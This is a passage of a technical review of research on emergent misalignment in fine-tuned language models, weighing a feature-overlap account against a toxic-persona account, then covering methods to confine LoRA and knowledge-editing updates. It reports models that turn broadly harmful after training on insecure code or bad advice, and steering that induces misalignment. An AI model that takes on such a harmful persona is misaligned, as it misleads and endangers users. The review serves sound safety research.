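| Model | Similarity to toxic features: secure code | Similarity to toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
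| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Activations in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions have a cosine of about 0.02, and the largest of 100 such cosines is usually about 0.05. The secure-code features are thus no closer to toxic features than random directions are, while the insecure-code features are about four times closer. The insecure-code features are closer than the secure-code features in all five models, so there is probably a real connection.

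It may come from features that appear in both the insecure-code and the toxic set, rather than from a connection between different features. The paper does not report how many SAE features the two sets share, and each shared feature has a cosine of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 were shared, the average would be about 0.21 even if the other 83 were no closer than chance. The classification request could cause this sharing, because the last token's activation probably contains the model's classification of the code as well as the code's properties. A feature for "this is bad" could then appear in both sets.

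Similarity predicts misalignment poorly across models. The three Gemma models fall in the predicted order, but this would happen by chance one time in six. Subtracting the misaligned answers that secure code also caused leaves counts of 41, 47 and 6 for the three sizes, which no longer match that order. Llama has the highest similarity of the five models but only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss has the second-lowest similarity and 81 misaligned answers. The overall correlation between similarity and misaligned answers is 0.03. This is a somewhat unfair test of the overlap account, because the SAEs came from different developers and have between 16,000 and 46,000 features. A larger SAE tends to split one feature into several similar ones, which can raise the similarity.

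Comparing datasets within one model avoids this problem, and overlap predicts misalignment better there. Gemma-2 2B gave 97 misaligned answers after training on insecure code (similarity 0.209), 297 after bad health advice (0.254), 419 after bad career advice (0.270) and 347 after bad legal advice (0.280), so only the last two are out of order. But the advice data also reverse the order of the two smaller Gemma models, as the 9B model gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model after health (546), career (503) and legal advice (538).

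Minegishi and colleagues also tracked the 2B model during training. The model's activations moved towards the insecure-code and toxic features as misaligned answers became more common. This fits the overlap account, but the rival account predicts it too.

These comparisons show whether one group of features, the toxic ones, lies closer to some training datasets than to others, but they don't test which behaviours change. A direct test would rank all features by their overlap with the trained ones, then check whether this ranking predicts which grow stronger. The researchers call their analysis "primarily correlational", because they did not move two features closer together and measure the effect on misalignment.

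### Removing the examples nearest to toxic features

Their filtering experiment comes closer to a causal test. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples whose activations were most similar to the toxic feature directions, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87 | 1.705 |
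| Half removed at random | 84 | 1.766 |
| Filtered by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

On Gemma-2 9B, the same filter reduced misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal left 53. The filter clearly beats random removal, but the difference between 57 and 59 is too small to show that it beats the judge.

It is less clear that the filter works because features overlap. The filter measures how closely the activation for a training example points along toxic directions, which is roughly how strongly the model represents the example as toxic. It doesn't measure the angle between an insecure-code feature and a toxic feature. We would expect the same result if harmful-looking examples caused harm for a reason other than feature overlap.

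The filter may also have separated insecure code from secure code. Training on the filtered data led to 57 misaligned answers, compared with 56 after training on secure code alone. The paper doesn't report how many of the removed examples were insecure. But the filtered model had slightly lower perplexity on insecure code than the model trained on a random half, which suggests that many insecure examples remained.

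### Overlap between prompts

The formula for a LoRA adapter contains a second kind of overlap, between the training inputs and a new prompt, and this has been easier to test. Li and colleagues' test prompts were 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each test prompt's activation was from this average. They then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness.

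Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data. The average rank correlation across twelve combinations of model and dataset was −0.73. For the original models it was −0.07, so the pattern comes from fine-tuning and not from the prompts alone. The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model and averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts before correlating them, which removes much of the noise. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness may explain part of the effect there, but not for insecure code.

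In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, an ICML workshop paper, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted harmlessness scores for a fine-tuned model's answers to individual questions. They took each question's activation from before fine-tuning, projected it onto 150 random directions, and fitted a regression from the squared projections to the scores. The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variance on questions left out of the fit.

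So the outcome is partly predictable before training, but the regression does not show that overlap is the reason. It was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could simply reflect which topics tend to produce harmful answers in any model with weak safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this explanation, as the misaligned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which had no safety training.

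Their other experiment measured overlap directly. For each test prompt, they computed how much of its activation lay along the 128 main directions of the training prompts. They also computed how well the changes that fine-tuning caused on training prompts could reproduce the change on the test prompt. At the last token of the prompt in layer 32, this overlap explained about 84% of the variance in how well the change could be reproduced. When they used random directions instead of the training prompts' directions, it explained 3%. In the final layer, the overlap with the training prompts' directions explained only 26%.

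Both studies support the claim that a prompt resembling the training inputs triggers more of what the adapter learned. Measuring this resemblance helps predict where behaviour will change, but it doesn't explain why the change is harmful, because it doesn't measure what the model learned to say.

### Features for who is speaking

On the overlap account, the harmful feature changes only because its direction overlaps with those of other features that training changes directly. On the rival account, training strengthens the harmful feature directly, because doing so makes the training examples more likely.

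This feature represents a persona, a character with consistent traits. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A character who gives dangerous advice about cars will probably give dangerous advice about money too. If training on bad car advice strengthens the representation of such a character, the model also gives bad financial advice, because later layers use that representation for both topics.

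To find persona features in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues ran the original and the misaligned models on 44 prompts and ranked SAE features by how much their average activity was higher in the misaligned models. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while making at most 10% of answers incoherent. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the toxic persona, activates on quotes from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other nine features activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

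The toxic persona feature also separated every aligned model in the tests from every misaligned one. It was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. This would happen if later layers responded only once the feature passed a threshold.

Training on data from another domain can repair a misaligned model, which is more evidence for a shared representation. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, 35 steps of training on correct health advice left it with a misalignment score of 0.5%. However, Rao and colleagues found that differences in answer length can make such recoveries look faster than they are.

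But these features do not all represent the same persona. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Different training datasets also activated different mixtures of the ten features. The persona account can therefore predict which behaviours change in more detail than the overlap account has so far, though Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how features relate to behaviour.

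*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. The researchers compared models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice with copies trained on good advice from the same fields. From the features whose activity differed most, they selected about 30 per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or a loss of safety behaviour. About a fifth of these caused misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from the same strongly shifted pool almost never caused misalignment.

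How much a feature had shifted did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. Most of the features that shifted furthest were related to things like prompt structure and particular tokens. So even if the overlap account is right about the geometry, predicting which features move most would not predict which behaviours change. The depths also match poorly. Vetter and colleagues found features that cause misalignment only in the middle layers they tested, while the similarity that Minegishi and colleagues measured was highest in early layers.

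Another of their experiments counts against a simple version of the persona account. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers with the same content clearly changed behaviour. So strongly activating a persona feature during training is not enough to reliably cause misalignment. Perhaps the model has to learn that the *assistant* is such a character, which a story about a villain doesn't teach it.

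### Do all misaligned models move in the same direction?

If one persona caused all emergent misalignment, different training data should move the activations in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported such a convergent direction, which they computed as the average difference in activations for each misaligned model. According to Li and colleagues, the directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

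Li and colleagues checked whether this holds for code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. The average was −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code, which means almost no similarity. The format of the data accounts for part of the difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions for bad medical advice and for the same advice rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46.

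They also removed these directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction from insecure code increased them to 15.28%. This increase is harder to interpret than the cosines, because removing a direction can disturb a model in many ways. Still, if every misaligned model shared a single direction, removing the one from insecure code would have reduced misaligned answers.

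The convergent direction therefore seems to apply to advice and general chat, but not to everything that causes emergent misalignment. This limit matters because insecure code is the standard example of emergent misalignment. The persona account could still be right if there are several personas, as the ten features in GPT-4o suggest, but it would then need to include a way to predict which one a dataset will strengthen.

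### Why learning only the narrow behaviour is harder

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice could in principle produce a model that gives bad medical advice and is otherwise unchanged. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that this narrow solution is much harder to learn than the general one, which is to be harmful everywhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, the finding is based on measures of efficiency and stability.

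Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules and looked for runs that fitted the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. When tested on 200 or more questions, no run was more than about four points better on a 100-point scale than a run that fitted the data less well. This doesn't rule out that other methods could find a narrow solution.

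The persona account explains the difficulty easily: the model already has a feature for harmful characters, but it has none for someone who is harmful only about medicine. But overlap between inputs gives the same result. Take the earlier example of ten equally strong features that accompany every training example, eight from the chat format and two from the task. A read direction that uses all ten needs a component of 0.1 along each to produce a response of 1, so its length is

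$$\sqrt{10\times 0.1^2}\approx 0.32$$

A read direction that ignores the chat format has to use 0.5 along each of the two task features, so its length is

$$\sqrt{2\times 0.5^2}\approx 0.71$$

The narrow solution needs weights more than twice as large to fit the training data equally well. Weight decay and gradient descent from a small starting point both favour the solution with smaller weights, but that solution gives 80% of the response on an unrelated question in the chat format. So we cannot tell which account is right from the finding that narrow solutions are harder to learn.

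### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the rival account more directly by looking for the persona representation before any fine-tuning. All the experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral prompt, then ran that answer through the model twice with different system prompts. One described the writer as giving reckless and harmful guidance, and the other as careful and helpful. Since the answer was identical both times, any difference in activations over its tokens came from the description of the writer. Nadaf collected these differences for twelve prompts and 24 layers in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions per domain.

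To compare two domains with direction matrices $U_a$ and $U_b$, Nadaf computed

$$\frac{1}{4}\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2$$

This measure of overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide and about 4/5,120 = 0.0008 if they are random, since this model has 5,120 dimensions. The average over all pairs of domains was 0.513, or 657 times the random value.

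That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system prompts used nearly the same sentence about the writer in every domain and so would be expected to have similar effects. Differences in writing style, such as formal versus casual, gave an even higher value of 0.801. A better reason to take the shared persona subspace seriously is that about 82% of it lies outside the shared style subspace. Whether fine-tuning uses the persona subspace is a separate question.

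#### The first training step

Nadaf tested this at the start of training. The test used a margin, defined as the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned one, averaged over a set of unrelated questions. For each dataset, Nadaf computed the cosine between the first optimiser step and the direction that raises this margin fastest.

| First step on | Cosine |
|---|---|
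| Insecure code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Ordinary harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Insecure code pushed the model towards misalignment less than harmless chat did. One would expect the opposite if the model treated insecure code as evidence of a malicious writer. Every dataset of real text raised the margin, and Nadaf does not know why.

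The persona account does better when insecure code is compared with the same code presented as teaching material. Insecure code raised the margin more than the educational version did in 69% of the 75 groups of test prompts. But the average difference was only about 7% of the shift the two datasets shared. After 375 training steps, this difference had disappeared from the model's answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version.

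#### Removing and adding the subspace

The experiments that changed the persona subspace directly gave much larger effects. These used a version of it taken separately at three middle layers.

| Experiment | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to the original model's activations, at rising strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector of equal length |
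| Remove it from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

The first result comes from 2,100 answers across three training runs. The remaining answers were more coherent than before, so the removal did not simply break the model. But the random subspace is a weak control, because four random directions out of 5,120 contain on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, while the persona directions may contain far more. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equally active part. The persona subspace also overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character (cosine 0.565), but removing only the part at right angles to that direction still gave 0.0%.

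The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. The model's rate of following the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf measured both the narrow and the broad behaviour with the same judge's alignment score, so a model that gives good advice everywhere necessarily scores zero on a task that consists of giving bad advice. The model learned neither behaviour, rather than only the narrow one. It may need the persona subspace to learn bad advice at all, or the removal may have taken away its ability to represent any harmful character.

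The effect of removing the subspace also depends on timing. When Nadaf removed it only while an already misaligned model was answering, misalignment fell by about a third. So the subspace seems necessary for misalignment to form, but a trained model can express misalignment without it.

The second result shows that these directions are enough to cause misalignment in a model that has never been fine-tuned. Nadaf extracted them by telling the model that the writer was harmful, so one would expect them to have this effect. The result therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning causes misalignment through the same directions.

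#### Why the weight gradient did not matter

The third result is the most informative about overlap. Removing the subspace from the gradient was meant to stop training from writing along the persona directions, but the misalignment rate stayed the same. (This arm trained only the two kinds of matrices that write into the residual stream, so it has its own baseline.) In the simplest version of gradient spillover, an update strengthens a harmful feature because part of what it writes points along that feature's direction. Here, that part wasn't needed to produce misalignment. Most likely, the update wrote along other directions, which later layers turned into the persona directions.

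Evidence from finished adapters supports this. In three misaligned models that others had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the change in weights, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. But when Nadaf kept *only* the part of the gradient that writes along the persona directions, 11.5% of answers were misaligned. So writing directly along these directions can cause misalignment in this model but isn't necessary for it.

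#### Spreading bad data over more domains

Nadaf argues that the persona account also leads to a distinctive prediction about variety, because a writer who gives bad advice in four fields looks more generally malicious than one who gives the same amount in one field. With the total amount of data fixed, training on four domains together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2. Adding up four separately trained adapters raised it by 115.6, and a harmless four-domain mixture raised it by 115.2.

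The excess of about 13 is statistically clear, but it depends on the measure. On the full margin, which also counts the aligned answers, joint training scored 9.2 below the combined adapters. The judged answers are also inconclusive. The four-domain mixture made 26.9% of answers misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains, but that difference could be due to chance. A mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%.

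### What tells the two accounts apart

Nadaf concludes that the evidence favours the persona account, and counts the removal and addition experiments as support. These experiments are less decisive than Nadaf suggests, because they show that misbehaviour depends on the persona directions but not why training strengthens them. Removing the persona subspace would prevent misalignment equally well if the toxic features lay in that subspace and training on insecure code strengthened them through overlap.

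Other observations separate the accounts better:

- The educational version of the insecure code caused almost no misalignment in GPT-4o. That already counted against overlap with the code features alone, and it also fits the persona account. Its weight is limited because the contrast did not show up in the judged answers of Nadaf's model.
- Misalignment persisted when Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weight gradient. This counts against direct overlap between what the adapter writes and the persona directions.
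- Directions from code and advice barely align, which counts against a single shared persona. It doesn't contradict the similarity that Nadaf found between misaligned models, with an index of 0.90, because all three of those models had learned from bad advice.
- Harmless chat pushed towards misalignment more than insecure code did at the first step, which neither account predicts.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models give less harmful answers as prompts get further from the training data. When they instead used a system prompt to tell the original models to act evil, harmfulness did not consistently fall with distance. They take this as further evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil persona. That seems right for a persona that is equally active on every prompt. But a system prompt is present in every conversation, while an adapter responds more strongly to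 some inputs than to others. An adapter that strengthens a persona feature mainly on prompts resembling its training data would also produce the decline they found after fine-tuning.

Both accounts can be true because they describe different steps. Overlap between inputs affects how strongly a prompt triggers the adapter. The persona features explain why one change affects advice about medicine, money and marriage together. Overlap between feature directions can then spread the change further. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten features are more similar to each other than random directions are, so strengthening the toxic persona feature should also slightly strengthen some of the sarcasm features.

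Minegishi and colleagues proposed that a harmful feature moves only because it lies near the trained one, and this is the least supported part of the overlap account. The cosine between an insecure-code feature and its nearest toxic neighbour is 0.209, so a push along the first moves the second only about a fifth as far. Many such pushes could add up, but a feature that training strengthens directly can move without them.

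An experiment could separate the two contributions by splitting the persona subspace into a part that overlaps with the insecure-code features and a part orthogonal to them, then removing each part from the activations during fine-tuning. Removing only the overlapping part should prevent the misalignment if overlap is the cause, but leave much of it in place if training strengthens the persona independently of the overlap.

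## Can an update be confined to chosen directions?

An adapter can cause side effects by writing along the wrong directions or by responding to the wrong inputs. A developer can try to prevent the first by restricting the columns of $B$, which limits what the adapter can add to an activation, and the second by restricting the rows of $A$, which limits the inputs that trigger it. Only the restriction on $A$ can guarantee that the model processes some inputs exactly as before, because an adapter adds nothing when it doesn't respond to an input.

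### Starting the write directions from SAE features

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, choose an adapter's write directions before training starts. Their goal is to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. For each layer they select, they proceed as follows:

1. Run safe and unsafe answers through the model and a published SAE. For each SAE feature, compute how much its average activity differs between the two sets.
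2. Keep the 30% of features with the largest differences and take their decoder directions.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions that best summarise a larger set.
4. Use a QR decomposition to turn the result into unit vectors at right angles, along with a basis for everything outside their span.
5. Multiply the first 16 vectors by 0.1, put them into $B$ in place of the usual zeros, and train.

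Step 2 is not very selective. If the 30% refers to the whole dictionary of about 16,000 entries, it keeps about 4,900 directions, more than twice the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations. PCA then does most of the selecting, and it favours directions that many of the kept features share, ignoring how strongly each feature differed between safe and unsafe answers.

The selection finds relevant features, although most of the features it selects have labels unrelated to safety. A language model classified about 35% of them as safety-related based on their labels, compared with less than 5% of random features. Amplifying the selected features made answers to harmful prompts less toxic, and suppressing them made the answers more toxic.

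The SAEs and the adapter are also mismatched. The SAEs describe the residual stream, while the paper's LoRA baseline adapts the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers. The new method trains the same number of weights, so it presumably adapts the same matrices. Only the output matrix writes into the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, a decoder direction doesn't have the right length for the other three, whose outputs have 2,048 or 1,024 numbers.

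Wang and colleagues trained on about 11,500 conversations in which an assistant resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers, plus some ordinary instructions. A judge model rated answers to attempts held out of training. They measured ability as average accuracy on five standard tests of science, common sense and reading.

| Model | Safe answers, LoRA | Safe answers, SAE start | Ability, original | Ability, LoRA | Ability, SAE start |
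|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.6% | 96.8% | 0.431 | 0.362 | 0.366 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.411 | 0.350 | 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.670 |

(The paper's text gives the 2B model an ability of 0.400 with the SAE start. The figure here comes from its main table.)

If the scores are taken at face value, the method avoided most of LoRA's loss of ability in the two larger models and almost none of it in the smallest. But the Gemma scores are hard to trust. Three of the five tests have four answer options and two have two, so guessing would score about 0.35 on average. Both original Gemma models score only slightly above that, and the larger one scores lower than the smaller. Something in the test set-up probably kept their scores below their real ability. The Llama scores are more informative, and on Llama the method scored 0.018 higher than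 LoRA.

The gain in safety is larger and appears in all three models, but some of it may still be noise or selection. The 96.8% for Gemma-2-2B is the best result from ten choices of layers. Using layer 10 alone gave 92.8% and layer 20 alone gave 96.2%, but using both gave 86.6%, which is worse than plain LoRA. If such a small change can lower the score by ten percentage points, repeated runs are needed to confirm a gain of nine in one model. The researchers also didn't count refusals of harmless requests, which are the most likely side effect of training a model to refuse.

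It is also unclear whether the SAE causes the gain. Ordinary LoRA changes only $B$ in its first step, but here $B$ starts with 16 perpendicular columns, so both matrices can learn from the start. Starting $B$ from 16 random perpendicular directions of the same length would help test this, but the reported ablations do not include that control.

#### Does the update stay in its subspace?

Starting $B$ in a chosen subspace does not keep it there, because the gradient for $B$ can point outside the subspace and the main version of the method does not remove that part. By the end of training, the span of $B$ had rotated from its starting position by an average of 41 degrees in Gemma-2-2B, 44 in Llama-3.1-8B and 54 in Gemma-2-9B. A direction at 41 degrees to a subspace has 57% of its squared length inside it, and a direction at 54 degrees has 35%. The model with the best safety score had the largest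 rotation, so confinement can't explain the results.

An optional loss term keeps the directions closer to where they started. It reduced the angle to between 10 and 13 degrees, but safe answers in Gemma-2-2B fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{sub} = \lVert P_{orth}\,h\rVert^2$$

where $P_{orth}$ keeps only the part of an activation outside the chosen subspace. This is an odd choice, because it penalises everything the model represents outside those few directions, including things the adapter never touched. A penalty on the *change* in $h$ would come closer to the aim. Freezing $B$ and training only $A$ would confine the adapter's writes exactly.

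Even confining an update exactly to chosen directions may not prevent the side effects that matter most. When Nadaf prevented training from writing along the persona directions, misalignment stayed the same, most likely because later layers turned other changes into the persona.

### What the recovery theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also present a theorem that an SAE can find the right subspace while a method that works on raw activations cannot. Suppose safe and unsafe answers differ in $r$ features, whose directions span a subspace $S$. The SAE method looks for these features one by one and returns a direction for each. The raw-activation method returns a single vector, $\delta$, which is the average activation on safe answers minus the average on unsafe ones. In the theorem, error is the distance between the projections onto the true and recovered subspaces.

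Without noise, $\delta$ lies inside $S$. Subtracting its projection from that of $S$ leaves a projection onto the remaining $r-1$ dimensions, so

$$\lVert P_S - P_\delta\rVert_F = \sqrt{r-1}$$

For 16 features, the error is about 3.9, and more data cannot reduce it. This is only because one vector cannot span 16 dimensions, so the error would be the same if all the features were at right angles and the model had no superposition.

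A rank-16 adapter learns 16 write directions from the gradients of many examples rather than computing an average difference, so the theorem doesn't describe what LoRA learns. A fairer raw-activation method to compare with LoRA would apply PCA to the differences between many pairs of examples, which can return as many directions as needed. Nadaf obtained four persona directions per domain in much this way.

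The bound for the SAE method is more interesting, because it gets worse when features overlap:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{2\sqrt r\,\nu}{\sigma_0-\sqrt r\,\nu}$$

Here $\nu$ is the error in each decoder direction, and $\sigma_0$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the true feature directions. For two features at right angles, $\sigma_0=1$, so an error of $\nu=0.1$ gives a bound of 0.33. If their cosine is 0.8, $\sigma_0$ falls to 0.45 and the bound rises to 0.92, close to the rival's error of 1. The actual error may be smaller than the bound, but the theorem guarantees little for strongly overlapping features.

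It also assumes that unrelated features have exactly the same average activity on safe and unsafe answers. Real refusals differ from harmful answers in length, tone and vocabulary, so the selection will also pick up features that track these differences. Even a perfectly recovered subspace overlaps with features outside it, for the same reason that every write in the earlier two-dimensional example affected at least one of the two neighbours.

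### Protecting chosen inputs

Restricting the read directions allows a stronger guarantee. Collect the inputs that a layer receives on text whose treatment should not change, and make them the columns of a matrix $K_0$. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as these inputs. The matrix

$$P = I - QQ^\top$$

removes everything in that span, so $PK_0=0$. Now replace the update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W P$:

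$$(W+\Delta W P)K_0 = WK_0$$

For a LoRA adapter, the update becomes $BAP$, where $P$ projects out the protected input directions. Each read direction (a row of $A$) loses the part that responds to protected inputs, so the layer's output on those inputs does not change, whatever the columns of $B$ are.

This also works across layers. If the first adapted layer gives the same output on a protected text, the next adapted layer receives the same input as before, and the argument applies again. So if $K_0$ contains the inputs for all of the text's tokens at every adapted layer, the whole model's output on that text is unchanged, which no restriction on the write directions can guarantee.

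If $K_0$ contained the eight chat-format features from the earlier example, the adapter could not read them, and its response to an unrelated question would fall from 80% to zero.

As on the write side, protection requires a longer direction. Suppose that a new input has length 1 and only 4% of its squared length lies outside the protected span. To respond to that input with strength 1, the read direction must be at least $1/\sqrt{0.04}=5$ times as long as it would be without protection. An unprotected input of length 1 that points along the read direction then triggers a response of at least 5.

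If the protected inputs span the whole space, $P$ is zero and the layer can't learn anything. This is the normal case in a language model, because a modest amount of text supplies more activations than a layer has dimensions. Practical methods therefore treat directions as empty when the protected inputs vary little along them. The output on a protected input $x$ then changes by

$$\Delta W P x$$

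which is small only if both $Px$ and the update are small. Suppose $Px$ has a length of 0.01. An update of strength 1 along it changes the output by 0.01, and one of strength 50 changes it by 0.5.

### Thousands of edited facts

The best-known use of this idea is to change single facts, such as which city a landmark is in. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, edit the last matrix of a feed-forward block, which they treat as a lookup table. The input, or key, encodes a subject and a relation, and the output, or value, encodes the answer. Earlier methods searched for an update that stored the new facts while changing the old ones as little as possible, so the two aims competed. AlphaEdit projects the update first and then minimises

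$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

The first term stores the new values $V_1$ under the keys $K_1$. The second keeps the update small, and the third protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The solution for a batch of 100 facts has rank at most 100, so it is also a low-rank update, though the researchers calculate it directly instead of training it.

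$K_0$ contains the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. The edited matrix in Llama 3 8B takes inputs of only 14,336 numbers, so a true null space is unlikely to exist. The method instead keeps the directions for which $K_0K_0^\top$ has an eigenvalue of at most 0.01.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an earlier method. Its scores on six tests of general language ability stayed level through 3,000 edits, while models edited with the older methods scored close to zero after 2,000. On this evidence, the projection prevents the loss of general ability that older methods caused after many edits.

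AlphaEdit is much less effective at protecting related facts. The researchers also tested subjects similar to the edited ones, for which the answer should not change. Llama 3 8B preferred the correct answer in 89.5% of these cases before editing, 67.9% after editing with AlphaEdit, and 51.6% after editing with MEMIT. In GPT-J, an older open model, AlphaEdit reduced the rate from 83.1% to 75.5%. The keys of related subjects resemble those of the edited ones, and 100,000 facts can't include every related subject. There was no drop on a second dataset, whose unrelated questions are less similar to the edits.

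#### Beyond 3,000 edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits and then tested up to 10,000. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer for edited facts. Width is the number of inputs to the edited matrix.

| Model | Width | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
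| Llama 3 8B | 14,336 | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 6,400 | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |

One suggestion is that the null space fills up at around 5,000 edits. The results at 10,000 edits fit this idea. The two widest models did best, and a matrix with $n$ inputs can store at most $n$ independent associations exactly, or fewer if it must preserve old ones.

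The results at 5,000 edits are harder to believe. All four models scored just under 50%, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give, even though their widths differ by more than a factor of two. GPT-J then recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. More edits wouldn't free up space in a full null space, so an error in the runs or the evaluation at 5,000 seems more likely. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

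Other tests give better evidence that the protection weakens as edits accumulate. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. The protected sample contained facts from Wikipedia, and the method does not specifically protect refusals.

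The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even after the researchers replaced a faulty text-generation function. The researchers could not tell whether the edits or the published code caused this. If the edits did, the standard scores did not reflect it, because they only compare the probabilities of two answers.

AlphaEdit failed on two newer models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 45% of the edits worked, and correct answers about related subjects fell from 86% to 55%. In Phi-3, the edits had almost no effect. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's normalisation step after the feed-forward block is the cause, and say it invalidates the mathematics of the projection. This step could well explain why the new facts were not stored, because AlphaEdit assumes that the block's output reaches the residual stream unscaled. But the guarantee for protected inputs still holds, because if the block's output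 on such an input is unchanged, the normalised output is unchanged too. The damage to related facts must therefore come from inputs that the sample did not cover, or covered only approximately.

### Protecting knowledge with 256 questions

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to ordinary LoRA training in *LoRA-Null*. They run 256 factual questions from NQ Open through the model to find the directions along which each layer's inputs vary least. They initialize $A$ and $B$ from the part of $W$ that reads these directions, then subtract $BA$ from $W$ so that the model starts unchanged. One version trains both matrices, while the other freezes $A$ so that the adapter keeps reading only these directions throughout training.

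The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on maths problems. TriviaQA is another set of factual questions, and GSM8K measures what the model learned about maths.

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.51 | 18.83 | – |
| LoRA | 45.95 | 1.16 | 42.99 |
| Random $A$, frozen | 45.45 | 3.38 | 35.86 |
| LoRA-Null, both trained | 50.02 | 7.98 | 44.43 |
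| LoRA-Null, $A$ frozen | 51.20 | 9.70 | 44.95 |

With a random frozen $A$, the model has the same number of trained weights as in the last row, but it retained much less knowledge and learned less maths. Freezing $A$ therefore doesn't explain the last row's better results, which probably come from the choice of read directions. LoRA-Null also starts $B$ from parts of $W$ instead of zeros, which may explain some of the better maths score.

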